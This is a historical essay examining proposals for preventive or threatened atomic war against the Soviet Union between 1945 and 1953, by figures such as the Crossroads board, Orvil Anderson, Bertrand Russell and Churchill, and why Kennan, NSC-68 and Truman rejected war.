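The American lead in atomic weapons could not last. Nearly all the experts thought other countries would inevitably get the weapons too, though they disagreed about how soon, and many had little faith in their own estimates. Losing the lead would be a power shift in Fearon's sense, and if the Americans waited, they might also lose the chance to strike first.

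The last step was to deny that striking first would be aggression, which mattered because American leaders believed that Americans should never attack first. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) quotes a 1947 report on the air war against Japan in which Major General Orvil Anderson of the Air Force made this case. Anderson argued that an enemy commits an overt act of war when it builds a force intended for America's eventual destruction, and that destroying that force before the enemy can use it "is defensive action and not aggression".

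It was also the weakest step. A fleet of bombers looks much the same whether its owner means to attack or to deter an attack, so Anderson's rule depended on a judgement about Soviet intentions. A Soviet general could have used the same rule to justify bombing the United States, since American planners were choosing Soviet targets for atomic bombs from 1946. According to Gentile, many American officers did expect the Soviets, if they chose war, to open it with a surprise air attack on American cities. That expectation gave advocates of striking first another reason not to wait.

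### The early papers, 1945 to 1947

The American papers from these years contain three positions that are easy to confuse. Some people wanted the United States to start a war. Others wanted the president to have legal authority to strike as soon as he learned that an enemy was preparing an atomic attack. Military planners worked out how to fight if Moscow started a war, which was their job whatever they thought of the other two positions.

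The earliest papers mostly concern planning. On 15 September 1945, less than two weeks after Japan signed its surrender, the Army Air Forces sent General Leslie Groves, the head of the wartime atomic project, a study of how many bombs the country needed for its security. Groves (1945), in *Atomic Bomb Production*, replied that the number was excessive. In October the Joint Chiefs approved a report on the bomb's effect on warfare. It proposed attacking industrial areas and centres of population to make an enemy "yield through terror and disintegration of national morale". The passage Gentile quotes concerns how to use the bomb and does not address who would start the war. Arai (2008), in *U.S. Nuclear Deterrence Strategy*, finds that the chiefs also discussed the idea of a first strike before the armed services were reorganised in 1947.

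Groves went further in early 1946. A memorandum by him is the first document listed in the State Department's *Foreign policy aspects of United States development of atomic energy*. Historians usually quote him as arguing that a realistic United States would let only firm and trusted allies make atomic weapons, and would destroy any other country's capacity to make them before it became a threat. He was contrasting this with the idealism he saw in American policy, so the passage is closer to a complaint than to a plan. Still, he had in mind a preventive attack, years before the other country could use a bomb.

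The war plans of 1946 to 1948, such as Pincher, Broiler and Crankshaft, called for an early and heavy air offensive against Soviet industry. Gentile shows that the planners were thinking more about winning a war than about deterring one. But the studies behind the plans predicted that the Soviets would avoid a major war for several years, and that any such war would result from Moscow misjudging the risks. An officer could plan to bomb Soviet factories in the first days of a war without wanting to start one.

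A memorandum that the Joint Chiefs wrote in February 1947 is harder to classify. They worried that a surprise attack would leave American industry no time to convert to war production, so they wrote that it was important to recognise early that a war was "practically at hand". Entering it early, they argued, would bring important military advantages and might be essential to stop the Soviet Union from dominating the world. They may have meant that the United States should join a war in Europe sooner than it had in 1917 or 1941, or that it should attack first.

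A month earlier Lieutenant General Albert Wedemeyer, the Army's director of plans and operations, had told the National War College that the Soviet Union would have atomic weapons within a few years and could inflict a catastrophic defeat in a surprise attack. Gentile groups Wedemeyer with the men whose thinking led to the idea of preventive war. The lecture, as Gentile reports it, contained only a warning, but Wedemeyer was by then a member of the Crossroads board, which did make a proposal.

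### How the Crossroads board wanted to redefine aggression

Karl Compton, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, chaired the board, and he was one of three civilians among its seven members.

 

The other four were two generals, Wedemeyer and Lewis Brereton, and two admirals. The chiefs had asked them to judge the results of the tests and comment on strategy. They held their last meeting on 24 June 1947, and by 4 August the Division of Military Application's *Final Report of the JCS Evaluation Board for Operation CROSSROADS* (1947) had recommended cuts to their text on behalf of the Atomic Energy Commission. The board's report is usually dated December 1947, but that is the date of the chiefs' paper about releasing it.

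The board noted that the United States had always waited for an attack before using force. Its members thought that such patience would now court catastrophe. They wanted the country to keep its policy of non-aggression and change what counted as aggression. Their scheme would have worked like this:

1. Congress would define by law which acts were aggression or "incipient attack", and would include the readying of atomic weapons against the United States.
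2. It would turn the definitions into standing orders for the president, revise them from time to time, and decide whether to publish them or keep them secret.
3. A much better intelligence service would watch the world for such acts.
4. When it found one, the president would consult the Cabinet and then have a duty to order atomic "retaliation" to prevent the attack.

Most of the proposal would authorize pre-emptive attack, but one paragraph goes further. The board wrote that making and stockpiling bomb material might be harmless when one nation did it, while the same acts by another nation at another time might "call for swift action in the national defense". A country can make such material long before it can attack anyone, so a law written in these terms could have allowed a preventive war against the Soviet Union for building its first bomb. The National Security Archive's *Operation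 Crossroads 70 Years Later* (2016) describes the whole proposal as authority for preventive war, a description that fits that paragraph better than the others.

The scheme had two obvious difficulties. The board insisted that only Congress could make war and that it could never delegate the power. But if Congress had issued standing orders years in advance, the Cabinet would have decided when the war began, based on an intelligence report. A false report could also have started an atomic war, and the board admitted that the United States had never had an intelligence service good enough for the task.

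Its members did not want one, and wrote that only outlawing war and putting such weapons under international control could remove the danger. Their first recommendation was that the chiefs support plans for a guaranteed peace. They asked for the power to strike because they did not expect to get that guarantee soon.

### What the Joint Chiefs and Forrestal did with it

In December 1947 the Joint Chiefs prepared a censored version of the report for James Forrestal, by then secretary of defense, to take to Truman. They bracketed the passages on redefining aggression, which they considered "basically of a political nature and thus beyond their purview", and asked Forrestal to draw the president's attention to them before he decided whether to publish.

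Gentile takes this to mean that the chiefs agreed Truman should consider a strategy of striking first. Their paper only partly supports that reading. The chiefs did not reject the idea and had no military objection to making it public. But they asked Truman to decide about publication, which he could have done without deciding whether the United States should ever strike first.

The paper also shows that a small edit was enough to hide the proposal. The board had written that if an enemy "prepares an attack", American forces should be able to overwhelm him before he could do significant damage. Compton suggested changing this to "attacks" if Truman disliked it, and the chiefs agreed. The new wording made the strike a response, but it also made the sentence much less plausible, because a country already under atomic attack could hardly expect to win before it suffered serious damage.

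Forrestal, who in April 1945 had preferred an early showdown with the Russians, added a covering letter. According to Gentile, he explained that the bracketed passages called for a law that would redefine aggression and require the president to order atomic retaliation to prevent or hinder an atomic attack. Gentile thinks Forrestal chose the word "retaliation" to avoid fully backing preventive war. But the board had already used the word to mean a strike made before the enemy attacks. Forrestal was probably just summarising the report, so the letter is weak evidence of his own opinion.

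Compton was fairly satisfied. He told the chiefs that bringing the passages to the president's attention had already achieved part of what the board wanted. Before agreeing to serve, he and another member, Bradley Dewey, had reserved the right to speak publicly about policy, and Dewey intended to do so. The report stayed secret until 1975. According to the National Security Archive, the State and Defense Departments did not want such a detailed public discussion of atomic warfare, and revealing the arguments for preventive war was diplomatically impossible.

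### The officers who wanted war

In April 1948 Rear Admiral Ralph Ofstie, who had signed the Crossroads report, sent a classified memorandum to the Navy's General Board, a group of senior advisers. Gentile says that Ofstie strongly advocated a preventive war fought largely with nuclear weapons. Ofstie also hinted that he would accept a surprise attack with bacteria if there were evidence that the Soviets meant to use biological weapons on the United States.

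Some Air Force officers published milder versions. Dale Smith, writing in the Air Force's journal in 1947, proposed sending bombers to the Soviet Union on one-way missions and argued that "the best defense is the first offense in force". In 1948 Colonel Matthew Deichelmann wrote that the public needed to be "enlightened" about the atomic danger so that the country's leaders would have the power to act against an enemy preparing to attack. Anderson, who became commandant of the Air War College in 1947, taught his officers that destroying the enemy's air power at its source was the only real defence.

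| Position | What would set off an American attack | Who held it |
|---|---|---|
| Start a war | The growth of Soviet power, with no attack in sight | Ofstie in 1948; Anderson by 1950; Groves in 1946, if an untrusted country began making bombs |
| Have authority to strike on warning | Evidence that an enemy was readying an attack | The Crossroads board; Deichelmann |
| Plan for a war begun by Moscow | A Soviet attack, or a crisis in which Moscow misjudged the risks | The authors of Pincher, Broiler and Crankshaft |

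It is hard to say how many people held the first position. In 1959 the nuclear strategist Bernard Brodie thought that preventive war had been a live issue before 1950 for "a very small but earnest minority" of Americans. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a later study, says the idea "never got a serious hearing". The handling of the Crossroads report mostly supports this. Although an official board had put a form of the proposal in writing, the chiefs passed it to their superiors as a question about a press release.

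### Civilian advocates

Some civilians also discussed attacking the Soviet Union. TIME's *Pax Americana*, an article from the late 1940s, mentions "cocktail-party pundits" who wondered aloud why the United States did not bomb Russia now. Some called the idea "anticipatory retaliation". A few argued on idealistic grounds that peace required a single world government and that one last war was the quickest way to get it. Henry Stimson, the retired war secretary, answered in a women's magazine that this was "worse than nonsense" and that Americans would be "tragically miscast" as conquerors.

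John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped design the plutonium bomb and co-founded game theory, is the best-known name on most lists of civilian advocates. The evidence is a remark that Life magazine printed in 1957, after his death. He is supposed to have said that if someone proposed bombing the Russians tomorrow he would ask why not today, and if they proposed five o'clock he would ask why not one. Friends may well have remembered the gist correctly, but a joke about timing, recalled years later, doesn't show how he thought such a war would go or what he expected to happen after it.

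James Burnham, a philosopher and former Trotskyist, is a more doubtful case. He certainly believed that the struggle with communism was already a kind of war. His *Partisan Review* essay *Rhetoric and Peace* (1950) rejected containment, appeasement and neutrality, and held that peace required the elimination of communist power. He hoped to achieve this through a worldwide political and psychological campaign "without the last desperate resort" of atom bombs, which he otherwise expected to be used. This evidence suggests that he wanted to bring the Soviet system down by other means before war became unavoidable. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell also appears on such lists, although he mainly wanted to threaten war.

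### Matthews and Anderson, August and September 1950

The loudest calls for preventive war came a year after the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb. By the advocates' own reasoning, the best time to strike had passed, because they could no longer promise to stop the Soviets from getting the bomb, only from building a large arsenal. But the Soviet bomb was no longer just a prediction, and since June 1950 American soldiers had been fighting a Soviet ally in Korea. The increase in calls for war may also look sharper than it was, because men like Ofstie had already made their case in secret.

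On 25 August Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, spoke at the 150th anniversary of the Boston naval shipyard. *What Are We Waiting For*, a set of research notes on the controversy, summarises the speech from its published text. Matthews reminded his listeners that the American revolutionaries had started a war with Britain and been "aggressors for freedom". He saw the same cause at stake in Korea. He argued that the country should first prepare to resist any attack and then declare that it would pay any price for peace, "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". Americans would become "aggressors for peace". He admitted that this was an unusual role for a democracy but did not think Americans could refuse it.

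The administration disowned the speech within days. On 30 August The Charlotte News, a North Carolina newspaper, praised Truman for correcting both Matthews and General MacArthur, who had made his own statement about defending Formosa (now Taiwan). Its editors worried that such remarks would mislead other countries about American policy. The left-wing National Guardian's *Call for U.S. aggression is an old story* (1950) put the word "repudiating" in quotation marks. It also printed a 1944 statement by the president of General Electric that the tendency to war was inevitable. That statement is weak evidence of a plan to attack the Soviet Union, which was then an ally.

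Matthews also received letters of support. Edwin Hopkins of New York sent him the words of a marching song called "What Are We Waiting For". According to the research notes, many Americans backed preventive war because they saw the bomb as a sure way to win and had little idea how many bombs the country had or how hard it would be to deliver them. That may be right about the people who wrote in, but their letters cannot show how common their view was.

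Anderson spoke next. According to TIME's *The Five Nests*, his three- or four-hour lectures recommending an atomic attack on Russia had become well known, and a reporter from the Montgomery Advertiser went to Maxwell Field in Alabama to ask whether he would repeat the recommendation on the record. He did, telling the reporter, "We're at war, damn it." He said that, if ordered, he could break up Russia's "five A-bomb nests in a week", and that he thought he could explain to Christ that he had saved civilization. He later admitted that he had made up the number five.

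Anderson also told the reporter that he did not advocate preventive war, only "the shedding of illusions". He could say this because he thought the war had already begun, as he had argued in 1947. But he was still proposing preventive war, because he wanted to attack "before it's too late" and described no imminent Soviet attack.

General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, suspended Anderson, ordered an investigation and announced that the Air Force was "primarily an instrument for peace". Anderson had been teaching these ideas to officers for years, and according to TIME many of them said the same things in private, but he lost his command for saying them to a newspaper. Matthews, a civilian appointee, kept his job. Brodie wrote to Anderson on 2 September that the affair had put his view before the nation more forcefully than anything else could have. Anderson next took charge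 of a wing in Texas that, according to TIME, had "nothing to do with global strategy" and trained aircraft mechanics and riggers.

Truman publicly ruled out preventive war in his broadcast of 1 September, telling the country, "We do not believe in aggressive or preventive war." *No War Unless Russia Wills* (1950), an article in the Wanganui Chronicle, a New Zealand newspaper, printed the text.

### Time weighs war now against war later

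TIME's *War Now?* (1950) compared a war that year with a showdown in 1953 and with a later one. The magazine expected people to keep asking the title's question, since anyone who might be bombed was bound to wonder whether he could prevent it.

Its editors fairly presented the advocates' argument that America's effective lead in atomic weapons would probably never be greater than it was in 1950. Military men expected the Russians to have a couple of hundred bombs soon, enough to destroy America's industrial centres, and more American bombs would not change that.

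The editors first objected that Anderson could not do what he promised. He might destroy the factories, but the Soviets had hidden the bombs they had already made. The editors guessed that there were between 10 and 60, enough for terrible retaliation. Meanwhile the Red Army would overrun Western Europe, which could not stop it. If American bombers wrecked Soviet cities, the Soviet leaders could move into the undamaged cities and factories of the West. The United States would then have to bomb its own friends, invade Europe against an army with atomic weapons, or leave the Soviets there. The editors concluded that preventive war in 1950 was "military nonsense", whether or not it was wrong.

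They preferred to prepare for a showdown by 1953. If 60 good European and American divisions were defending Western Europe by then, the Red Army would have to fight hard, use up its stores of fuel and ammunition, and need more from its factories. American bombers could then cripple it by destroying those factories. So the United States could have a better chance of winning in 1953, even though its lead in bombs would be smaller.

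This challenges an assumption the advocates had hardly defended, that the American chance of victory would shrink along with the atomic lead. If rearming Europe could raise that chance, the United States had no reason to rush into war in 1950, when its chance of a clean win was poor anyway.

However, the sixty divisions in TIME's own plan, stationed in Germany and France, would not stop Soviet bombers from reaching American cities such as Chicago, and the Soviet Union would have many more bombs by 1953. The editors wanted radar, fighters and civil defence at home, but conceded that these could only reduce the damage. They also warned that the allies would be worse off than before if they started to rearm and stopped halfway.

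## The case for threatening war instead of starting it

TIME weighed a war in 1950 against a war a few years later. Others hoped that the atomic monopoly would make war unnecessary. They wanted the West to give Moscow terms and fight only if Moscow refused them. If the threat worked, the Soviet Union would be unable to build atomic bombs, which was most of what the advocates of preventive war wanted, and the West would not have to drop any. The threat would lose much of its force once Moscow had a bomb, so its supporters were in as much of a hurry as the officers who wanted war.

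### What Bertrand Russell proposed

Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, counts more than a dozen public statements that Russell made between 1945 and 1948 about Russia and war. Russell had opposed the First World War and people often took him for a pacifist, but he thought a few wars were justified, including the one against Hitler.

Russell was still writing his first essay on the atomic bomb, *The Bomb and Civilization* (Russell, 1945), when he heard about Nagasaki. He wanted an international authority to control all uranium and be the only body able to make atomic bombs, but he expected the American and Soviet governments to refuse. Otherwise, the Americans could use their lead to insist that every country disarm unless it joined them in a close military alliance. If this took "one or two wars", he thought they would be short and America would win. He considered this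 plan worse than an international authority but better than the end of civilised life, and he feared that American respect for international justice would rule it out.

On 1 September he wrote to a friend, Gamel Brenan, that only one thing could save the world, an American war on Russia within two years and a world empire based on the bomb. He added that he "should not dream of advocating" it. By 20 October he was advocating something close to it in the magazine Cavalcade. The Western countries would form a confederation and press the Soviet Union to join. He thought it might hesitate and then agree. If it still refused after time for "mature consideration", war would be justified, and "a casus belli would not be difficult to find". He set four conditions for such a war:

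- The country could not be persuaded peacefully to join.
- The confederation could win without exhausting itself.
- The world government would be democratic.
- The purpose was a system in which wars would be less likely than before.

Moscow would have had to let in inspectors and give up its right to arm itself and make war as it chose, but it could have kept its socialist system. After June 1946 Russell often asked only that Moscow accept the Baruch Plan, the American proposal for international control of atomic energy.

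He did not always threaten. In the House of Lords on 28 November 1945, he wanted to offer the Russians the secret of the bomb in return for real cooperation, and hoped a frank explanation would convince them (Hansard, 1945). By 30 April 1947 he had lost that hope, and told the Lords that inspection was "the one thing they cannot stand" (Hansard, 1947). If persuasion failed, he wanted the willing countries to form a tight alliance and frighten Russia into joining it, which would give Russia all the advantages of membership.

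He was blunter on 3 December 1947, when he told the Royal Empire Society that the alliance could say to Russia, "if you will not join us we shall go to war with you". He was inclined to think Russia would give way. If it did not, and the West acted soon, he thought the world might survive the war and emerge with a single government. The writer Harold Nicolson (1947), who was in the audience, reported in *Marginal Comment* that the suggestion shocked "some of the good liberals present".

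Russell became gloomier in 1948, after the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia. In March he still recommended the threat but did not say whether he thought it would work. In May he wrote privately to Walter Marseille, an American psychiatrist, "I do not think the Russians will yield without war." He expected such a war to leave Western Europe "lost to civilization for centuries" but still thought it worth fighting. He also told Marseille that he hoped he was wrong, and that waiting would be immeasurably valuable if it let the West defend its lines in Germany and Italy.

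### Whether Russell advocated preventive war

The argument has centred on a talk Russell gave at Westminster School in London on 20 November 1948. Someone asked about Britain's chances of surviving another war. Russell replied that "if the present aggressive Russian policy was persisted in", the West could fight before Russia had atomic bombs, fight after it had them, or submit. He dismissed submission and said the choice between the other two was clear to him. Newspapers reported that he wanted war at once. Nigel Lawson, a pupil in the audience who later became chancellor of the exchequer, remembered it the same way half a century later. But in the talk itself, Russell had said that the only option was to strengthen the Western alliance and hope the Russians saw that they could not win.

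Perkins distinguishes calling for war outright from calling for war only if Moscow rejects international controls. He also asks whether the person making the threat expects it to work. On his reading, Russell expected Moscow to give way when he threatened war in public from 1945 to 1947, and expected a refusal only in the letter to Marseille. Perkins calls both positions forms of preventive war, but he thinks the public one is much easier to defend because Russell did not believe it would lead to fighting.

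Russell's expectations varied more than this suggests. Perkins himself notes that on 24 November 1947 Russell told Albert Einstein that frightening Russia was the only hope of peace, "and that a slender one". Nine days later Russell told the Royal Empire Society that Russia would probably give way.

The philosopher David Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, argues that Russell did not, because advocating a war means aiming at it and Russell aimed to prevent one. He compares Russell to a police officer who warns a suspect that he may face the death penalty unless he confesses. The officer wants a confession, unlike a prosecutor who asks for the death penalty after the verdict. Blitz also argues that preventive war would have contradicted Russell's principles, which allowed war only against real aggression. But Russell's Cavalcade article made a wider exception.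 It let a group of nations building a world government fight any opposition that they could not overcome peacefully and could defeat without exhausting themselves, even if the other side had not attacked anyone.

Blitz is less convincing on the Marseille letter. He attributes its harshness partly to the Berlin blockade, but the full blockade began on 24 June. When the letter was written in May, the Soviets were only restricting traffic.

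Lackey (1984), in *Russell's contribution to the study of nuclear weapons policy*, is the harshest of the three. He says that an ultimatum demanding that a state give up its sovereignty hardly differs from a plain call for war, since no state will accept it. Perkins answers that Moscow would have lost only its freedom to arm and fight. This correction is fair, but Russell's own remark about inspection suggests that Moscow would have found even that loss very hard to accept.

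The three scholars largely agree about what Russell wrote, and differ over what to call it. Blitz is right that Russell wanted to avoid a preventive war, but Russell was also willing to start one. When the BBC interviewer John Freeman asked him in 1959 whether he would have faced the consequences if the Russians had not given way, Russell said "I should", because "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called". Such a war would have been preventive because Moscow would have refused a treaty but would not have been about to attack.

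### His denials and corrections

Eight days after the Westminster talk, Russell wrote to The Observer that he had not urged immediate war and had only said that the democracies should be ready to use force and should let Russia know it. In the New Statesman in 1951, he admitted that he had once hoped threats might persuade the Russians to accept the Baruch Plan. Both statements were accurate, but in 1953 he told The Nation that the story of his supporting a preventive atomic war was "a Communist invention", which is true only if preventive war means an attack without an ultimatum.

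Marseille published the letter in October 1954. In 1959 Russell told Freeman it was "entirely true" that he had advocated preventive war and that he did not repent of it, though he went on to describe a threat of war. Later that year he explained that at the time of his 1953 denial he had "completely forgotten" ever favouring such a threat. That cannot be right, because the 1953 letter referred readers to his 1951 letter, which described the threat. In his autobiography he wrote that he had made the suggestion casually in 1948, in one private letter and one speech. He left out everything he had said about it from 1945 to 1947.

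Perkins suspects that Russell, by then a leader of the peace movement, confessed to the milder policy to draw attention away from what he had told Marseille. Blitz thinks Russell gave in to critics who kept confusing a threat with an attack. Neither can prove a motive. Russell's earlier texts are better evidence of what he proposed than his confused later accounts.

### Churchill's version

Churchill had the same idea within days of hearing that the first atomic test had succeeded. On 23 July 1945, according to Brooke's diary, he said that if the Russians insisted on doing this or that, the West could tell them that it could "just blot out Moscow", and he named other cities. Brooke tried to calm him by pointing out that the idea rested on one experiment. This was talk among colleagues, and Churchill was out of office three days later.

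Churchill returned to this idea as leader of the opposition. On 23 January 1948 he told the House of Commons that the best chance of avoiding war was to "bring matters to a head" with the Soviet government and reach a lasting settlement through formal, private diplomacy. At Llandudno in Wales on 9 October, he told his party's conference that the West was more likely to get such a settlement without bloodshed if it made its demands before the Russians also had the atomic bomb. He did not say in either speech what should happen if Moscow refused.

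In April 1948 Lewis Douglas, the American ambassador in London, reported to Washington that Churchill privately wanted to tell the Soviets to leave Berlin and eastern Germany and withdraw to the Polish frontier, or the West would raze their cities. Churchill believed that they would yield, but Douglas thought the idea had obvious practical weaknesses. Compliance would have been easier to verify than with Russell's demand, because everyone could have seen whether the Red Army had left Germany, but its departure would not have stopped Soviet scientists from building a bomb.

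### What a threat needs in order to work

Suppose a settlement is worth 1 to the side making the threat, war now 0 and waiting 0.6. A threat that ends in either settlement or war is then better than waiting only if the chance of a settlement is above 60 per cent. If war now is worth more than waiting, the threat is worth making however small that chance is. Russell's letter to Marseille comes close to the second case, which is why it reads so much like a call for war.

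The same figures show why Moscow might not have believed the threat. If Moscow refused, a Western government that valued war at 0 and waiting at 0.6 would have done better to back down, and Moscow could have worked this out in advance. It would have had reason to believe the threat only if it thought that the West preferred war to waiting, or had staked too much prestige on the demand to bear retreating. An ultimatum was therefore least likely to work for the people it attracted most, who hated the idea of using the bomb.

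Nicolson saw this difficulty. Fifteen years earlier he had written a novel in which a peaceful country used its monopoly on the atomic bomb to impose peace on the world. He now thought that a peaceful country would have scruples about using the bomb, and that everyone knew how guilty Americans felt about Hiroshima. American editors may not have liked the idea of a threat either. BRACERS's *Record Detail for 121383*, an entry in the catalogue of Russell's letters, notes that five American periodicals refused his 1946 article on the bomb before the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists printed it, but does not give their reasons.

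A public threat also makes it harder for the other side to give in. Blitz faults Russell for never answering George Kennan, the American diplomat who proposed containment. Kennan warned in 1947 that tactless threats could make it too damaging for the Kremlin to yield, even when yielding was otherwise sensible. An ultimatum would also have given up surprise, which the Crossroads board valued highly.

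Even if the Soviet Union had accepted, the agreement would have been hard to verify and enforce. Russell told the Lords in April 1947 that the Soviet offer on inspection covered only factories declared as atomic plants, so Moscow could avoid inspection by calling a plant something else. A Labour peer who spoke later in the debate doubted that even full inspection would help, since a country acting in bad faith could hide a plant in remote Siberia. He argued that a nation frightened into an agreement would break it when it got the chance, which is the commitment problem again. Russell's solution was to give all the bombs to an international authority, so that Moscow could not become strong enough to break its word. But the authority would still have needed inspectors to make sure that nobody was building more.

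The same peer had asked Americans who favoured war what they would do after Russia surrendered, and whether they would occupy all of it. He said they usually avoided answering. An ultimatum left that question open too. Lackey thinks merely delivering an ultimatum might have led the Red Army to invade Western Europe, and the United States had far too few bombs to be sure of stopping it.

### How Moscow behaved under the monopoly

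No Western government gave Moscow the kind of ultimatum Russell wanted, so the nearest evidence is how Soviet leaders acted when they knew only the United States had the bomb.

The foreign ministers of the wartime allies met in London in September 1945 to begin work on the peace treaties. Stimson had noted in his diary that James Byrnes, the American secretary of state, was counting on the bomb to help him there. Molotov was as stubborn as ever, and the talks ended in a "breakdown", as Lord Cranborne called it in Hansard (1945). According to *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a study of Soviet conduct in these years, Molotov took a hard line to show that the bomb did not frighten him. Stalin gave the same reason for Soviet firmness in general. The talks are therefore evidence against the idea that having the bomb would be enough to win concessions. They are weaker evidence about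 an explicit threat, because Byrnes did not make one, and Molotov might have been just as stubborn without the bomb.

In private, Soviet leaders took the bomb seriously. Stalin said in public in 1946 that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves, but he had already ordered a crash programme to build one. He also avoided direct clashes with the United States. He dropped his request for an occupation zone in Japan when Truman refused it, and he withdrew his troops from Iran in 1946, about two months after the agreed date. He may have been cautious for other reasons, since his country was in ruins.

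The Berlin blockade was bolder. The Western powers were turning their parts of Germany into a state, and Molotov said that losing in Germany would mean losing the war the Soviets had just won. On 24 June 1948, more than a year before their first atomic test, the Soviets finished cutting the land and water routes from the western zones to Berlin. The American atomic monopoly did not stop Stalin from putting heavy pressure on the West over something he cared about this much.

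Stalin enforced the blockade cautiously. His forces made no preparations for an immediate attack, and they largely left the airlift alone, though jamming its radar would have seriously disrupted it. Soviet officers kept working with Western officers at the centre that managed air traffic into the city, and West Berliners could still buy food and coal from the Soviet zone.

In July the Americans announced that they were sending sixty B-29 bombers, the type that had bombed Hiroshima, to Britain. These sixty could not carry atomic bombs, and the Soviets probably knew it. Soviet policy did not change after they arrived. The Politburo had approved new air defences, chiefly for Moscow, on 30 June, two weeks before the announcement, so Soviet fear of American bombing did not depend on the deployment.

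The historian David Holloway concludes that the monopoly probably made the Soviet Union more restrained in using force but less willing to compromise, for fear of seeming weak. The record fits this, but historians have little direct evidence that Soviet leaders considered the risk of an atomic attack when deciding what to do about Berlin. If Holloway is right, the bomb was better at discouraging a Soviet attack than at getting Moscow to sign an agreement, which Russell's plan required.

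Stalin was also the one making demands in Berlin. He wanted the West to postpone the new German state, and when the airlift succeeded he had to choose between shooting down aircraft and giving up. He lifted the blockade in May 1949 in return for a meeting of foreign ministers, and the West went ahead with its plans. He could retreat without losing much because he had never committed himself to going to war by a fixed date, as the West would have done under Russell's ultimatum.

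## The case for waiting

### Kennan's view of Stalin

In February 1946, George Kennan, who was running the American embassy in Moscow, sent Washington a long cable on Soviet policy. *Long Telegram* (Kennan, 1946) argued that the United States could solve its Soviet problem without a general war. Unlike Hitler, Kennan wrote, the Soviet leaders did not follow a fixed plan or take unnecessary risks. Reasoning with them was useless, but they respected force and usually withdrew when they met strong resistance. Stalin did as Kennan had predicted when he lifted the Berlin blockade in May 1949. Kennan added that if the Soviets' opponent has enough force and is plainly ready to use it, he "rarely has to do so" (*Long Telegram*, Milestone Documents). He also wanted to avoid showdowns that put prestige at stake, as an ultimatum would have done.

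Kennan doubted that the Soviet system would last. He pointed out in the telegram that nobody yet knew whether it could survive the transfer of power after Stalin. The best-known prediction in his July 1947 article, published under the name "X", was that American pressure would promote "either the breakup or the gradual mellowing of Soviet power" (reprinted in Nitze and Drew, *NSC-68*, 1994). He reasoned that a movement so sure of its triumph could not face frustration indefinitely without changing.

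Another passage from the article, which a university website prints under the title *George Kennan's Telegram*, counts against trying to settle the matter with one blow. Kennan thought the Soviet leaders would give way on a single issue more readily than Napoleon or Hitler had. But he thought one defeat would not discourage them for long, so their opponents needed a policy as steady as their own. In 1948 the National Security Council's *NSC 20/1* listed the gradual retreat of Russian power from Eastern Europe, by means short of war, among America's peacetime aims.

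The advocates of attack saw that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy American cities with atomic bombs, while Kennan expected the Soviet regime to weaken with time. Both could be right, in which case the West's task was to get through the dangerous years without a war and let the regime decline.

### NSC-68 considers war and rejects it

The Soviet atomic test of August 1949 made waiting look riskier. On 31 January 1950 Truman ordered a review of American aims in peace and war in light of the Soviet bomb. Paul Nitze, Kennan's successor as head of policy planning at the State Department, led the drafting. According to *NSC-68*, a chapter of a Nitze biography published by Cornell University Press, he thought the prospect of war was "considerably greater" than the previous autumn. He thought Moscow was taking bigger risks that might start a war by accident, though he did not believe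 it was plotting a surprise attack.

His team's paper, the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, went to Truman in April 1950. It compared four courses: current policies, isolation, war, and a much faster build-up of Western strength. The team began its discussion of war with the case in favour. Supporters held that the Soviet Union was already at war with the free world and held back from all-out force only because doing so suited it. General Anderson told a reporter much the same a few months later. Some also argued that free countries would probably never mobilise properly without the shock of war. Nitze's team called this "a powerful argument in the light of history". They offered no rebuttal in the paper, but wrote that the free world had to prove the argument wrong.

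Their first objection was military. The United States could attack only with atomic weapons. These could deliver a powerful blow, but the team cited an estimate that this alone would not make the Kremlin surrender, and that Soviet forces could still take most or all of Eurasia. The long war that followed would destroy the free institutions of Western Europe, which the attack was meant to protect. The passage gives no figures for these claims.

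The team also thought many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. The public would probably support the war once it began, but the team expected responsibility for starting it to be "morally corrosive", because many people would doubt that their government had honestly tried every way to reach a settlement. It expected such doubts to be more common abroad, especially in Western Europe after a Soviet occupation, because the occupiers would by then have killed their most articulate opponents.

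Even after a victory, the United States would struggle to build a stable order if much of the world thought the war unjust, and it would be little closer to winning the argument with communism. Elsewhere in the paper, the team ruled out demanding unconditional surrender or subjugating the Russians, since either would unite them behind the regime. The team did not describe what success in such a war would look like. Nitze tried to work out the war aims in another paper, NSC-79, but never finished it. A Labour peer had asked in 1947 what the advocates of war would do with a defeated Russia, and American planners still had no full answer in 1950.

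The team made one exception, for an attack that was "demonstrably in the nature of a counter-attack" to a blow already on its way or about to come. They advised being ready to strike "if possible, before the Soviet blow is actually delivered". They therefore rejected preventive war but kept the option of pre-emptive attack, as the Crossroads board had wanted. They did not adopt the board's suggestion that making bomb material might itself count as aggression. Their only comment on an ultimatum was that the United States was "not prepared to threaten the use of our present atomic superiority" to force agreements.

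Nitze's team was also campaigning for a larger military budget. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, later wrote that the paper's purpose was to "bludgeon the mass mind" of senior officials, a description Nitze disputed. The build-up looked moderate beside isolation and war, so the passage is not a neutral weighing of the options. But the team praised their opponents' best argument when they had no need to, and their objections to war were specific enough for a reader to challenge.

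### Truman's reasons

Truman gave his own reasons for rejecting preventive war in his broadcast of 1 September 1950. The rejection was the seventh of eight statements of American aims (Truman Library, 1950). "Such war is the weapon of dictators, not of free democratic countries," he said. He had spent most of the speech explaining why Americans were fighting in Korea under the United Nations flag. Fifty-three of the UN's 59 members had backed the response to the North Korean invasion, and he could hardly have kept their support while preparing a preventive war. Advocates of attack often invoked the 1930s. Truman did too, but he concluded that democracies should resist aggression when it happens.

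In later years, Truman spoke more about the damage an atomic war would do. In a May 1951 speech (Truman Library, 1951), he named American cities that an atomic attack might destroy. He thought the country would survive and win, but said such a war would still be a disaster. In January 1953, shortly before leaving office, he told Congress that atomic war was "not a possible policy for rational men".

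His best-known comment is from his memoirs, quoted in OnTheIssues' *Harry S Truman War + Peace*: "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." He also claimed he had always opposed even the thought of preventive war. The memoirs are weaker evidence than the broadcast because he wrote them after leaving office, but the two agree.

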